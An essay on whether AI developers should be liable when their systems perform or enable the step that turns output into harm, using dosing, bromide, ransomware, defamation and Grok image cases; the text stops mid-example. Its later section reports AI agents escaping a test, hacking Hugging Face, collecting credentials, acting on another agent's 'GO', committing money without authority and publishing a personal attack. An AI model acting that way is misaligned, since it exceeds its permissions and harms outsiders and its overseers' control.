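# Should AI developers be liable when their systems perform or enable the step that turns output into harm?

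## The rule and the chain from AI output to damage

In the United States, tort law mostly determines who pays when an AI system contributes to an injury. Tort law is the largely judge-made law under which people sue for harm that others have done them. One proposal would hold a developer liable for damage if its system performed the *conversion step* or helped someone else perform it. The conversion step is the event in a causal chain that turns an AI output into damage to a person, property or another protected interest. No settled legal doctrine goes by that name, and US negligence law already applies to AI developers without this test.

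A hypothetical pharmacy error shows how AI output can lead to damage. A developer trains a general-purpose language model and makes it available. A health-software firm, the fine-tuner, trains the model further on a smaller set of old prescriptions so that it will suggest doses. A reseller, which reaches the model through the developer's programming interface (API), sells access to a pharmacy chain. The pharmacy chain, the deployer, builds the model into its ordering software. A user at the pharmacy opens a refill request from a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The model suggests a daily dose. The software copies that into an order, the order goes through, and the patient, the victim, ends up in intensive care.

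In one version, the user is a pharmacist who reads the order and approves it. In the other, the user is a technician who has told an agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools) to process the morning's requests, and the agent submits the order without anyone checking it.

The two versions are closer than they may sound. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched a pilot in Utah in which an AI chatbot renews existing prescriptions. Under the plan Fortune (2026) reported, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, after which the AI works alone and the company samples 10% of its decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every order and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot is more cautious than the example, because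 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from changing a treatment plan, which would cover a switch from weekly to daily methotrexate. About three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

### What a court would ask today

According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win, the patient must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injury in a way the law recognizes.

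Duty is easy to establish when the injury is bodily. Everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024), so the patient can sue a developer she has never heard of. She would have a harder time if the agent had emptied her bank account instead, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, and existing negligence doctrine would hold nobody liable.

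A developer breaches its duty when it fails to take reasonable care. A court would consider, for example, whether the developer tested the model on dosing or warned downstream firms about errors it knew of. What counts as reasonable is unclear. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) doubts that the field has enough shared practice to define "reasonable" and suggests that courts might borrow the standard for physicians, which asks whether the defendant departed from an established custom of practice.

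Causation has two parts. The first is but-for cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. Nearly every company in the pharmacy chain meets this test if its mere involvement counts, since without the developer, for example, there would have been no model and no order. But a negligence claim requires that the company's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer can show that no sensible test would have caught the methotrexate error, the claim fails here. The developer can still be liable if others were also careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a standard jury instruction, covers cases where a defendant's negligence combines with other causes, and that negligence need not be the only cause.

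Proximate cause limits which but-for causes can make a defendant liable. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a widely used summary of US tort law, confines liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Releasing a badly tested dosing model is careless because it could lead to an overdose. If the van delivering the tablets runs over a cyclist, the model's suggestion is also a but-for cause of that injury, but no court would hold the developer liable for it. The word "proximate" is misleading because, according to a casebook from H2O, courts often hold a defendant liable whose link in the chain is not the closest to the injury. A rule built on the conversion step depends on a particular event near the end of the chain, so it is a different test from proximate cause, even where the two give the same answer.

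The pharmacist's approval brings in one more idea, the superseding cause: a later act that relieves an earlier actor of liability. California puts the burden on the defendant. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the developer would have to prove four things about the pharmacist's conduct:

- it came after the developer's own;
- a reasonable person would find it a highly unusual response to the situation;
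- the developer had no reason to expect the pharmacist to act negligently;
- the resulting harm was of a different kind from what one could reasonably have expected from the developer's conduct.

The last of these looks hopeless for the developer, since a wrong dose is the expected harm. Its best argument is that daily methotrexate is an error any pharmacist should catch. The notes to the instruction cite a 1998 case, *Martinez v. Vintage Petroleum*, which held that extraordinary negligence by the later actor removes the need to prove that the risk of harm was unforeseeable. *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) similarly reasons that it may make sense to hold only the second person liable when that person owes the victim a duty of care and ignores an obvious danger. Ordinary inattention by a busy pharmacist would not be enough.

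In the agent's case, the developer has no pharmacist to blame. It could argue that the AI itself was an independent actor that broke the chain, but Choi finds that argument much less persuasive than the others, since the developer released a volatile system without proper controls. California has also passed a statute that bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The developer has a better argument for blaming the fine-tuner if the further training made the model behave in a substantially different way.

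If the court finds several of them careless, the jury divides the blame. Suppose it puts the patient's losses at $1 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the pharmacy chain (which is liable for its employees' carelessness), 25% to the fine-tuner and 15% to the developer. The developer's share is then $150,000. In some states, the patient can collect more than that from the developer when the others cannot pay.

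According to the Restatement (Third), courts used to look for one "final" cause of an injury and excuse everyone who acted before it. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate the change with a railway crossing. A train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn, and a careless motorist then pushes a stopped car onto the tracks. Under the old approach, the motorist's act superseded the train driver's, and the train driver owed nothing. Under the Restatement (Third), both can be liable, and the jury divides the damages between them. But Goldberg and Zipursky deny that this describes what courts do. In their reading of the cases, courts still apply special, narrower rules of liability to someone who only created the opportunity for another person's wrong. They cite a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing, which a federal appeals court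 dismissed in 1999 because it found neither duty nor proximate cause. Existing law is therefore in dispute when a person acts between the AI output and the injury.

All of this is fault-based. Strict liability, by contrast, makes a defendant pay without proof of carelessness. It covers a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and some claims over defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are reluctant to add activities to the list, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

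Plaintiffs are already suing AI developers under existing tort law. In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over an overdose that they say followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The Daily Journal reported that their complaint pleads negligence and strict products liability. OpenAI also relies on traditional doctrine in its defence in a different case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has a project under way on liability for AI that also starts from existing common-law doctrine.

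### The rule itself

Stated exactly, the proposed rule is this:

> A developer is liable for damage that follows from its AI system's output if the system performed the step that turned the output into damage, or enabled a person to perform it.

A system *performs* the step when it takes the harmful action itself, with no human act in between. It *enables* the step when its help makes it possible, easier or more likely for a person to take that action. If the step is placing the methotrexate order, an agent that submits the order performs the step. If a pharmacist approves the order, the pharmacist performs the step and the model enables it by displaying a wrong dose as if it had been checked. The rule applies to the developer in both cases, provided that the model still counts as the developer's system after the fine-tuner has reworked it. One could argue that the step is instead the dispensing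 of the tablets or the patient's swallowing them, and the choice of step can change the result.

Others have drawn much the same line. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* covers models that "inflict, or are used to inflict" harm. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm", as quoted by Choi. But the bill kept the requirement of carelessness, and "materially" sets a higher standard than "easier or likelier". A great deal of accurate and useful information would meet the lower standard. For example, a correct answer about which drugs interact badly helps a nurse avoid the combination but also makes it easier for a poisoner to choose it.

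### Only ground, sufficient ground, or one factor

The wording above doesn't specify how much the step should matter in deciding liability. People debating the rule can easily have three different proposals in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

The step could be the **only ground** of liability. A developer whose system neither performed nor enabled the step would then owe nothing, however careless the developer had been. In a variation on the pharmacy story, the pharmacist types in the daily dose unprompted, and the model, which the chain bought as a second check, raises no alarm. That silence may not count as "help". Today the patient could still argue that the developer was careless in building and selling a checking tool that misses a notorious error. Under the only-ground version, she might have no case against the developer. This version resembles the old search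 for a final cause, since both let a court drop a careless defendant by focusing on one event, but it would excuse considerably fewer defendants because it also covers those who enabled the step.

Making the step a **sufficient ground** widens liability. The patient wins once she proves the step and the damage, however carefully the developer tested its model, which makes this a form of strict liability. It spares her an expensive dispute over training and testing records that the developer holds. But a developer that tested carefully and forbade medical use in its terms still pays when a pharmacy ignores them. This problem is worst when the system enables the step rather than performing it. Under the same rule, the fertiliser manufacturer that escaped liability in 1999 would have lost. These objections do not apply to the only-ground version, which can still require carelessness and add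 the step as a further requirement. A legislature could also adopt both versions, so that the developer pays if, and only if, its system performed or enabled the step.

If the step were **one factor among others**, negligence law would stay in place, and courts would consider who performed the step when answering the questions they already ask. The fact that the agent submitted the order itself might affect how much testing was reasonable, or the developer's percentage of the blame now that no pharmacist shares it. Critics could object that this version adds little, because a competent court would consider those facts anyway. That objection does not apply to the other two versions, which would change who wins.

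A legislature could also treat performing and enabling the step differently, making the first sufficient for liability and the second one factor among others. The developer would then be automatically liable for harm from the agent's order, but the patient whose pharmacist approved the dose would still have to prove carelessness.

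## Which event counts as the conversion step

In the pharmacy story, several events lie between the model's suggestion and the patient's hospital bed, from the order and its approval to the filling of the bottle and the daily tablets. Had any one of these not happened, she would have been fine. The proposed rule depends on the one that "turned" the output into damage, and there are at least four ways to define it:

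- **The last voluntary act before the damage.** This is the patient swallowing a tablet, although she had no idea it was dangerous.
- **The first act that touches the victim's protected interests**, such as her body, property, reputation or privacy. If the interest is her body, the act is swallowing the first tablet. If she also has a legal interest in an accurate medical record, it is the software's entry of the wrong dose, perhaps days earlier.
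- **The point after which nobody can stop the harm.** Daily methotrexate does its damage over days, and doctors have an antidote that works best early. The point of no return is therefore some tablet partway through the bottle, and nobody could say which.
- **The hardest step, without which the rest would fail.** Nothing in this chain is hard in the usual sense. The best candidate is getting a notorious error past the pharmacist.

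The choice of event matters most if the law treats performing the conversion step more severely than enabling it. The agent that submits the order unchecked performs the step if submitting the order counts as the conversion, but only enables it if swallowing the tablet does.

### Advice and code

The definitions come apart further in other kinds of case. In 2025 three physicians, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and stayed for three weeks. (The physicians never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so its exact advice is unknown.)

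For the code case, suppose a user gets a model to write a program that encrypts every file on a network, then sells the program to a criminal. On a Friday night, the buyer logs in to a hospital's network with a stolen password and starts the program. It encrypts files all weekend, and nobody notices until Monday.

| Definition | Bromide | Encryption program |
|---|---|---|
| Last voluntary act | The man's last dose before he fell ill | The buyer starts the program |
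| First contact with a protected interest | His first dose | The buyer logs in with the stolen password |
| Point of no return | Some dose that nobody could identify | Some moment over the weekend, with nobody at the keyboard |
| Hardest step | Thinking of bromide as a substitute for salt | Writing the program or stealing the password, depending on the buyer's skills |

In the hospital's case, the model helped the buyer start the program, because without the model there would have been no program to start. But it didn't help with the login. If the login counts as the conversion step, and developers are liable only for performing or enabling that step, the developer owes the hospital nothing. That seems an odd reason for the developer to escape liability, because the login did no lasting damage by itself.

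The point of no return depends on the hospital. If it keeps good offline backups, it can restore its files on Monday, so at least for the files there is no such point. The hardest step depends on the buyer. A skilled programmer could have written the program in an evening and would have struggled only with the password, while someone who can't program would have found the program harder than the password. So whether the developer is liable for the same code, used against the same hospital, could depend on how well the buyer can program.

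Still, the hardest-step definition has some merit for deliberate harm, because people mostly worry about AI helping with whatever was previously stopping the criminal. (How much help should count is a separate problem.) The definition works badly for accidents, though. In the bromide case, buying the powder and eating it were easy, and the unusual part was the idea, which apparently came from the model. The definition would therefore make the AI output the conversion step, when that step is supposed to be what turns the output into damage.

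### When the output is itself the harm

Some outputs need no further step to cause harm. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Defamation law treats a statement as published once it is communicated to someone other than the person it concerns, so any wrong to Walters was complete when Riehl read the answer. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

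The reader coming to believe the statement is a poor candidate for the conversion step in such a case, because believing something is hardly an act and it would be strange to say that a misled reader performed the harm. The last-voluntary-act definition works even less well, since the last thing anyone chose to do before the answer appeared was to ask an innocent question.

Sexual images raise the same problem when one system both makes and posts them. Grok, a chatbot from xAI, is built into the social network X. Users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Lawyers for the plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California say that Grok generated and spread hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors in this way.

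The best-known case is *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp.* Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in a New York state court on January 15, 2026. Newsday reported her allegations that one image altered a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, and that others showed her as an adult in sexualised positions or in a bikini with swastikas (St. Clair is Jewish). She says she reported the images, and that X first replied that they broke no rules but later promised not to allow images of her without her consent. According to her complaint, quoted in Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, the defendants then retaliated by cutting off her X income and "generating multitudes more" images.

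St. Clair sued the company and not the users who typed the prompts. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, lists her claims:

- strict liability for defective design, defective manufacture and failure to warn;
- negligence;
- public nuisance;
- unjust enrichment;
- deceptive business practices;
- intentional infliction of emotional distress;
- violation of statutory privacy rights.

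None of these claims requires a court to find a conversion step. The design claim comes closest, because she must show that the defective design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. But that factor doesn't have to be a particular event in the chain.

So far the two sides have mostly fought over where to hold the case. On the day St. Clair sued, xAI moved her suit to federal court and filed its own suit against her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to sue there. Within days the New York judge refused to order an immediate stop to the images, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (Mealey's, 2026). In July the judge also refused to pause the case's transfer to Texas while St. Clair challenged it in an appeals court, as *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026)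 reported. St. Clair has asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit, which she calls "jurisdictional bullying", and Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported that xAI wants it to continue. Neither ruling decides who is responsible for the images.

In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon also sued SpaceX, the Musk company that absorbed xAI in February, becoming the first states to sue over Grok's sexual images (Stanciuc, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, 2026). SpaceX is also denying liability to a British lawmaker over fake images of her (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026).

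In the case of St. Clair's images, the last voluntary act is a user's request. The point of no return is probably the posting, since strangers can copy a public image faster than anyone can delete it. The hardest step, at least for a user who can't edit photos convincingly, is making the picture. The first contact with a protected interest is making the picture if the interest is control over her own likeness, but posting it if the interest is her reputation. One plaintiff in the California class action alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X. If they wronged her, making them was enough to cause harm, so posting can't always be the conversion step.

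That leaves a court two ways to apply the rule when the output is itself the harm, and neither works well. It could hold that no conversion step exists. If that step is the only ground for liability, the developer would then avoid liability in the cases where its system harms the victim most directly. Or the court could count producing the output as the step. The rule would then mean only that a developer is liable when its system's output is harmful, and someone would still have to decide which outputs are harmful. A drafter could sensibly add a separate clause for such outputs, but the conversion step would then play no part in defamation and image cases.

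It isn't always obvious which outputs belong in this group, because the same output can be the harm in one claim and only a cause of it in another. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, writes that "the speech is the harm" when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. That is right about the distress of reading such a message. But if the family sues over a death, the user's own act came between the message and the death, and the case looks more like the bromide one.

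### One step or five

The four definitions all assume that a chain is already divided into steps. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to email a pensioner. Sending the message can be described as one event or as five: the model writes the text, a program fills in the address, the fraudster clicks "send", a server delivers the email, and the pensioner opens it. If it is one event, the model and the fraudster did it together, and a plaintiff can say that the AI system performed it. If it is divided into five, the model wrote the text and the fraudster sent it, so the AI system only enabled the sending.

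Philosophers have long disagreed about how to count actions. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson imagined flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and unknowingly alerting a prowler. He counted this as one action with four descriptions, whereas Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), would count four acts. Neither view helps a court much here. "Clicking the button" and "defrauding the pensioner" can be the same action if Davidson is right, so it makes no sense to ask which of them was the harmful one, while Goldman's view yields as many candidate steps as there are ways of describing what happened.

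Lawyers will choose the description of the conversion step that suits their client. According to The Verge, St. Clair's lawyers argue in her complaint that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", partly to avoid Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for what others post. In a separate dispute, xAI has sued a user for creating illegal images with Grok. It argues that its terms of service require him to cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*.

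Neutral observers also alternate between describing the system as performing the step and as enabling it. In January, the legal news service Mealey's summarised St. Clair's suit as alleging that Grok "created and posted" the pictures. In July, it summarised the same suit as alleging that Grok "allowed users to create and post" them. Under the proposed rule, the first wording describes performing the step and the second describes enabling it, though Mealey's presumably did not mean to take a position on the difference.

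### The last wrongdoer

Courts have already tried something close to the last-voluntary-act definition. Their old search for one final cause is also called the "last wrongdoer" rule, because it put liability on the last person in the chain to act wrongfully. In the English case *Vicars v Wilcocks* (1806), the defendant slandered a worker, whose employer then dismissed him before his contract was up. The worker lost his claim against the defendant because the court attributed the lost job to the employer, who had no right to dismiss him.

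Such a rule would strongly favor AI developers because they act early, so whenever someone misuses their system, the last wrongdoer is somebody else. Defendants still make arguments of this kind. In a recent suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened, but the jury was unconvinced, according to Rane in *The Foreseeability Paradox*.

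H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the most careful defence of the intuition behind the old rule in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They thought that judges and ordinary speakers share principles about causes, including one about voluntary acts. In their example, a man drops a lit cigarette in bracken, and the fire is about to go out when a second man deliberately pours petrol on it. The forest burns down. Most people would say that the man with the petrol caused the fire and the man with the cigarette did not, although the forest would have survived if either man had not acted. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the man with the cigarette would have caused the fire.

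For Hart and Honoré, an act breaks the chain in this way only if it is free, deliberate and informed, and the person means to bring about the harm. Someone who acts by mistake, under threat or in an emergency does not break it. This is a real improvement on the last-wrongdoer rule, and it sorts most of the cases here sensibly. The man who ate bromide didn't know that it was poisoning him, so his eating it doesn't break the chain. Nor does the approval of a pharmacist who misreads the dose. The criminal who bought the encryption program does break it. So, probably, does a user who asks Grok to undress a stranger, if Grok is only the user's tool. (Agents that act unprompted are harder to fit in, because Hart and Honoré were writing about human acts.)

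Developers could use this reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) considers a terrorist group that uses a model for recruitment. The model's creator could argue that the group broke the causal link to the harm by getting round the safeguards with elaborate prompts or further training. The group's act would be free, deliberate and informed, as Hart and Honoré require.

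But Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can be liable even when the causal chain is broken, if they carelessly gave someone else the opportunity to do harm. For example, someone who promises to lock a house but leaves it unlocked can be liable for a theft, even though the thief caused the loss. This is close to what the proposed rule calls enabling. A court can use their account to decide whether the developer caused the harm, but not whether the developer had a duty to guard against the person who did.

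### Why courts moved to foreseeable risk

Cases about that kind of duty are hard to reconcile with the old rule. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a railway in Virginia carried an 18-year-old woman past her stop, and the conductor had her walk back through an area known for its dangerous drifters. Two men raped her on the way. The court held that the railway could be liable, although a strict last-wrongdoer rule would have excused it because the rapists acted last and deliberately. The risk of an attack was the main reason it was wrong to make her walk, so the railway's duty not to expose her to attack would be worthless if the attack itself excused the railway.

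This reasoning became the modern approach. It fits the Restatement's limit on liability because the later wrong was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Courts also had less need to find one person to bear the whole loss once juries could divide damages by percentage, as in the railway-crossing example.

Foreseeability also shifts a court's attention from the last act before the injury to what the defendant could have expected when it acted. Rane traces the idea to judges working without a written code, and describes it as an expectation that people think through the likely results of their actions, including how others will react. A developer can try to do this before releasing a model, when it can't yet identify which voluntary act will be the last before an injury.

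The approach has weaknesses, some of which are worse for AI. Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how it is described, since "a user misuses the image tool" is easy to foresee but the exact sequence of events in a given case almost never is. Rane's "paradox" is that people can't instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, while those who could learn to predict it, mainly the developers, currently have the least incentive to try. If courts excuse whatever a developer didn't foresee, the developer benefits from not looking. Courts can instead ask what the developer *should* have foreseen, but that leads back to the dispute over testing records. Avoiding that dispute is the best reason to want the sufficient-ground version of the rule, even though it is hard to define.

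### Could a legislature list the steps?

A defender of the rule can reply that the law often uses vague terms. Juries decide negligence cases even though nobody can say exactly how fast is too fast on a wet road. Many conversion steps will be obvious, and courts can settle the rest case by case.

I think this reply is only partly right. If two jurors disagree about whether the step was the hospital login or the launch of the program, they are judging different events, and the model helped with only one of them. That differs from a disagreement about a driver's speed, where both jurors are judging the same thing. Courts can handle an imprecise boundary around a step once someone has decided which of the four definitions applies, but the word "conversion" doesn't settle that choice.

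A legislature could define the conversion step separately for each kind of harm, so that no general theory would be needed. For prescriptions, the step could be submitting the order; for malicious code, running the program; and for defamation, showing the statement to a third party.

Legislators have begun to do something similar for sexual images, though not to apply this rule. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such an image without consent. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims recover $150,000 to $250,000. Baldocchi describes the bill as covering individuals who knowingly produce, distribute, or solicit and receive the images, or possess them with intent to distribute. Minnesota has banned "nudification" software itself, which makes clothed people look naked.

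These laws apply to different events, and the DEFIANCE Act alone lists four kinds of conduct. Its drafters chose the conduct they wanted to deter, rather than the one event that turned an image into harm. That may well be the right way to write a statute, but it gives up much of the rule's appeal, which was that one test would show when a developer should pay. With a list, legislators decide who should pay and then name the step to fit that decision.

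Drafting the list is also difficult. xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban, and a federal judge refused, citing the state's interest in protecting people from the "dissemination of sexualized images", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But a ban on the technology applies before anyone disseminates an image. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for xAI or "nudify" apps, argues that the law is not narrowly tailored. However, a law that covered only public posting would not have covered the plaintiff whose images never appeared on X.

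Hilbert would divide liability among the actors involved instead of choosing one event as the conversion step. His proposal separates the making and use of an AI system into five layers: setting the system's objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and monitoring afterwards. A court would set each actor's share according to how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. In the St. Clair case, xAI might answer for several layers and the prompting users for one. But Hilbert concedes that it is still unclear who owes what share when many actors build one system, so much of the difficulty would lie in setting the shares.

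The main drawback of a list is that it leaves harms out. Legislators mostly list harms they have already heard of, and in 2024 they probably would not have included replacing table salt with bromide. If liability does not require a listed step, someone with an unlisted injury can still sue for negligence. If it does, that person has no claim against the developer until the legislature amends the list, which may be too late to help.

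## When the AI system takes the harmful action itself

The proposed rule is most convincing when the AI system performs the conversion step. If the agent submits the methotrexate order itself, the developer has no pharmacist to blame. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, which owes no duties and pays no damages, so the patient has to sue a company or a person. But several companies usually supply the software an agent acts through, and someone has usually given it instructions.

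### From instruction to execution

A model by itself only produces output such as text. To act, it needs a toolchain: an orchestration program that passes messages back and forth, connectors that turn the model's requests into commands, and outside services that carry out the commands. When a task requires a tool, the model writes a request that names it. The orchestration program checks whether the request needs approval, passes it to the connector and gives the model the result, and the model then writes its next request. One prescription refill might take three requests: one to open the patient's refill request, one to look up her record, and one to submit the order, which is the only step that can hurt her.

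| Point in the chain | At the pharmacy | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The technician types "process this morning's refills" | The user, within standing instructions that the deployer wrote |
| Plan | The model sets out to open each request, pick a dose and order it | The developer and the fine-tuner, through training |
| Choice of tool | The model picks "submit order" over "send to pharmacist" | The deployer, which chose the tools on offer; the connector's author, who described them to the model; the developer, through training |
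| Permission | The program finds that orders need no approval | The deployer, or a user who can change the setting |
| Execution | The connector sends the order to the dispensing system | The connector's author and whoever runs the dispensing system |

The developer strongly influences the plan, but the deployer decides whether the agent can submit orders. Many connector authors may also be involved. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connectors, lets one agent work across dozens of services in a session.

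Errors can occur after the model makes a correct request. Suppose the model requests one dose a week, as it should, but a form in another company's connector resets the frequency to "daily". The rule makes a developer liable when "its AI system" performs the step. If the system is the whole toolchain, the developer is liable for the other company's bug. If the system is only the model, it never performs the step, because a connector always sends the command. A drafter could avoid both results by making the developer liable for actions its model requests and for faults in connectors it supplies.

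A harmful action is easiest to stop when the system needs permission to take it. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. Yao notes that these checks address technical risk and wants them to also cover legally important acts, such as spending a lot of money or publishing claims about someone. An order for a dangerous dose is technically a routine network request, much like checking what is in stock.

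### Three incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026). The models were taking a very hard cybersecurity test and searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

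OpenAI describes these as actions "that no human directed" in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That account also contains most of what a plaintiff would need to argue carelessness:

- OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that it applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 100 times.
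- It had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on this test. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp how far the problem went, and the tests resumed.

One agent's decision to proceed bears on the permission stage. The agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". It treated that message as authorisation, although no person with authority over either agent had given any.

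On July 9, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another AI cloud platform. It found nothing that helped with the test, according to OpenAI, but it gained a foothold for later attacks and shared what it had discovered with the other agents.

Yao describes the other two incidents, which both involve agents working for private users. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

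In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and write a blog with minimal instructions, and had not read the post before it went up.

The Hugging Face case is the simplest for the proposed rule. OpenAI trained the models, set the task and chose the permissions, so it makes little difference which role the law emphasises. The Davos case is harder. The agent made the commitment, but Heyneman never paid the 24,000 francs, and the money he did lose followed his own decision to attend. Whether the agent performed the harmful step or only enabled it depends on whether that step was the commitment or his decision. In the maintainer's case, the agent plainly published the post. But people can run this kind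 of agent on their own machines and switch between models, so the maintainer might first have to find out whose model wrote it.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao sorts such cases by how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. The approach borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained intentional action through the plans that people commit to. Each type comes with its own body of law:

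- In *tool use*, the user controls every step and decides what to do with each result, as with a search engine. The ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- In *joint planning*, the user typically sets the goal and the agent works out the means. The user resembles a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients generally don't pay for harm done by a contractor's methods. Yao would usually put that liability on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained. (The type also includes people who carry out an AI's advice.)
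- In *drift*, the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. The user resembles an employer whose driver takes the van on a long private trip, which lawyers call a "frolic", and owes nothing. Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

To choose between them, a court would read the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step. Did a human set a goal? Does a chain of logged subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Did the step fall within the agent's permissions? And did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting outsiders?

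Heyneman hadn't authorised the Davos sponsorship, but it counts as joint planning under this test because buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into the event. Yao splits the attack on the maintainer into stages. The operator's original delegation was joint planning. The agent moved towards drift when it turned criticism of its code into a personal attack. It then published the post without review, which raises the question of whether the design should have required confirmation.

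The Hugging Face break-in, which Yao does not discuss, shows a weakness in the test. Most of what OpenAI describes is cheating, which counts as joint planning because the agents' goal was to pass and stealing the answers was a means to it. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials for the group, which looks like drift. One wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A court following Yao could therefore apply the contractor analogy to some agents and strict liability to others for the same break-in, even though the agents shared what they found and finished each other's work.

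The legal analogies also fail to show that the developer or deployer should pay. When a client escapes liability for a contractor's methods, the victim can sue the contractor, and when a driver goes on a frolic, the victim can sue the driver. An AI agent has no money, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in its place. That may be fair, but the contractor and frolic rules only explain why the user shouldn't pay. Yao needs a separate argument for making the developer pay, and bases it on the system's design. The strict liability part of that argument also depends on courts treating software as a product, which remains unsettled.

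### A vague instruction and an unread button

Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent, "Get the flat ready for the new tenants by Friday." The agent has access to his utility accounts and cancels the electricity. The current tenant has the flat until Sunday, and all the insulin in their fridge spoils.

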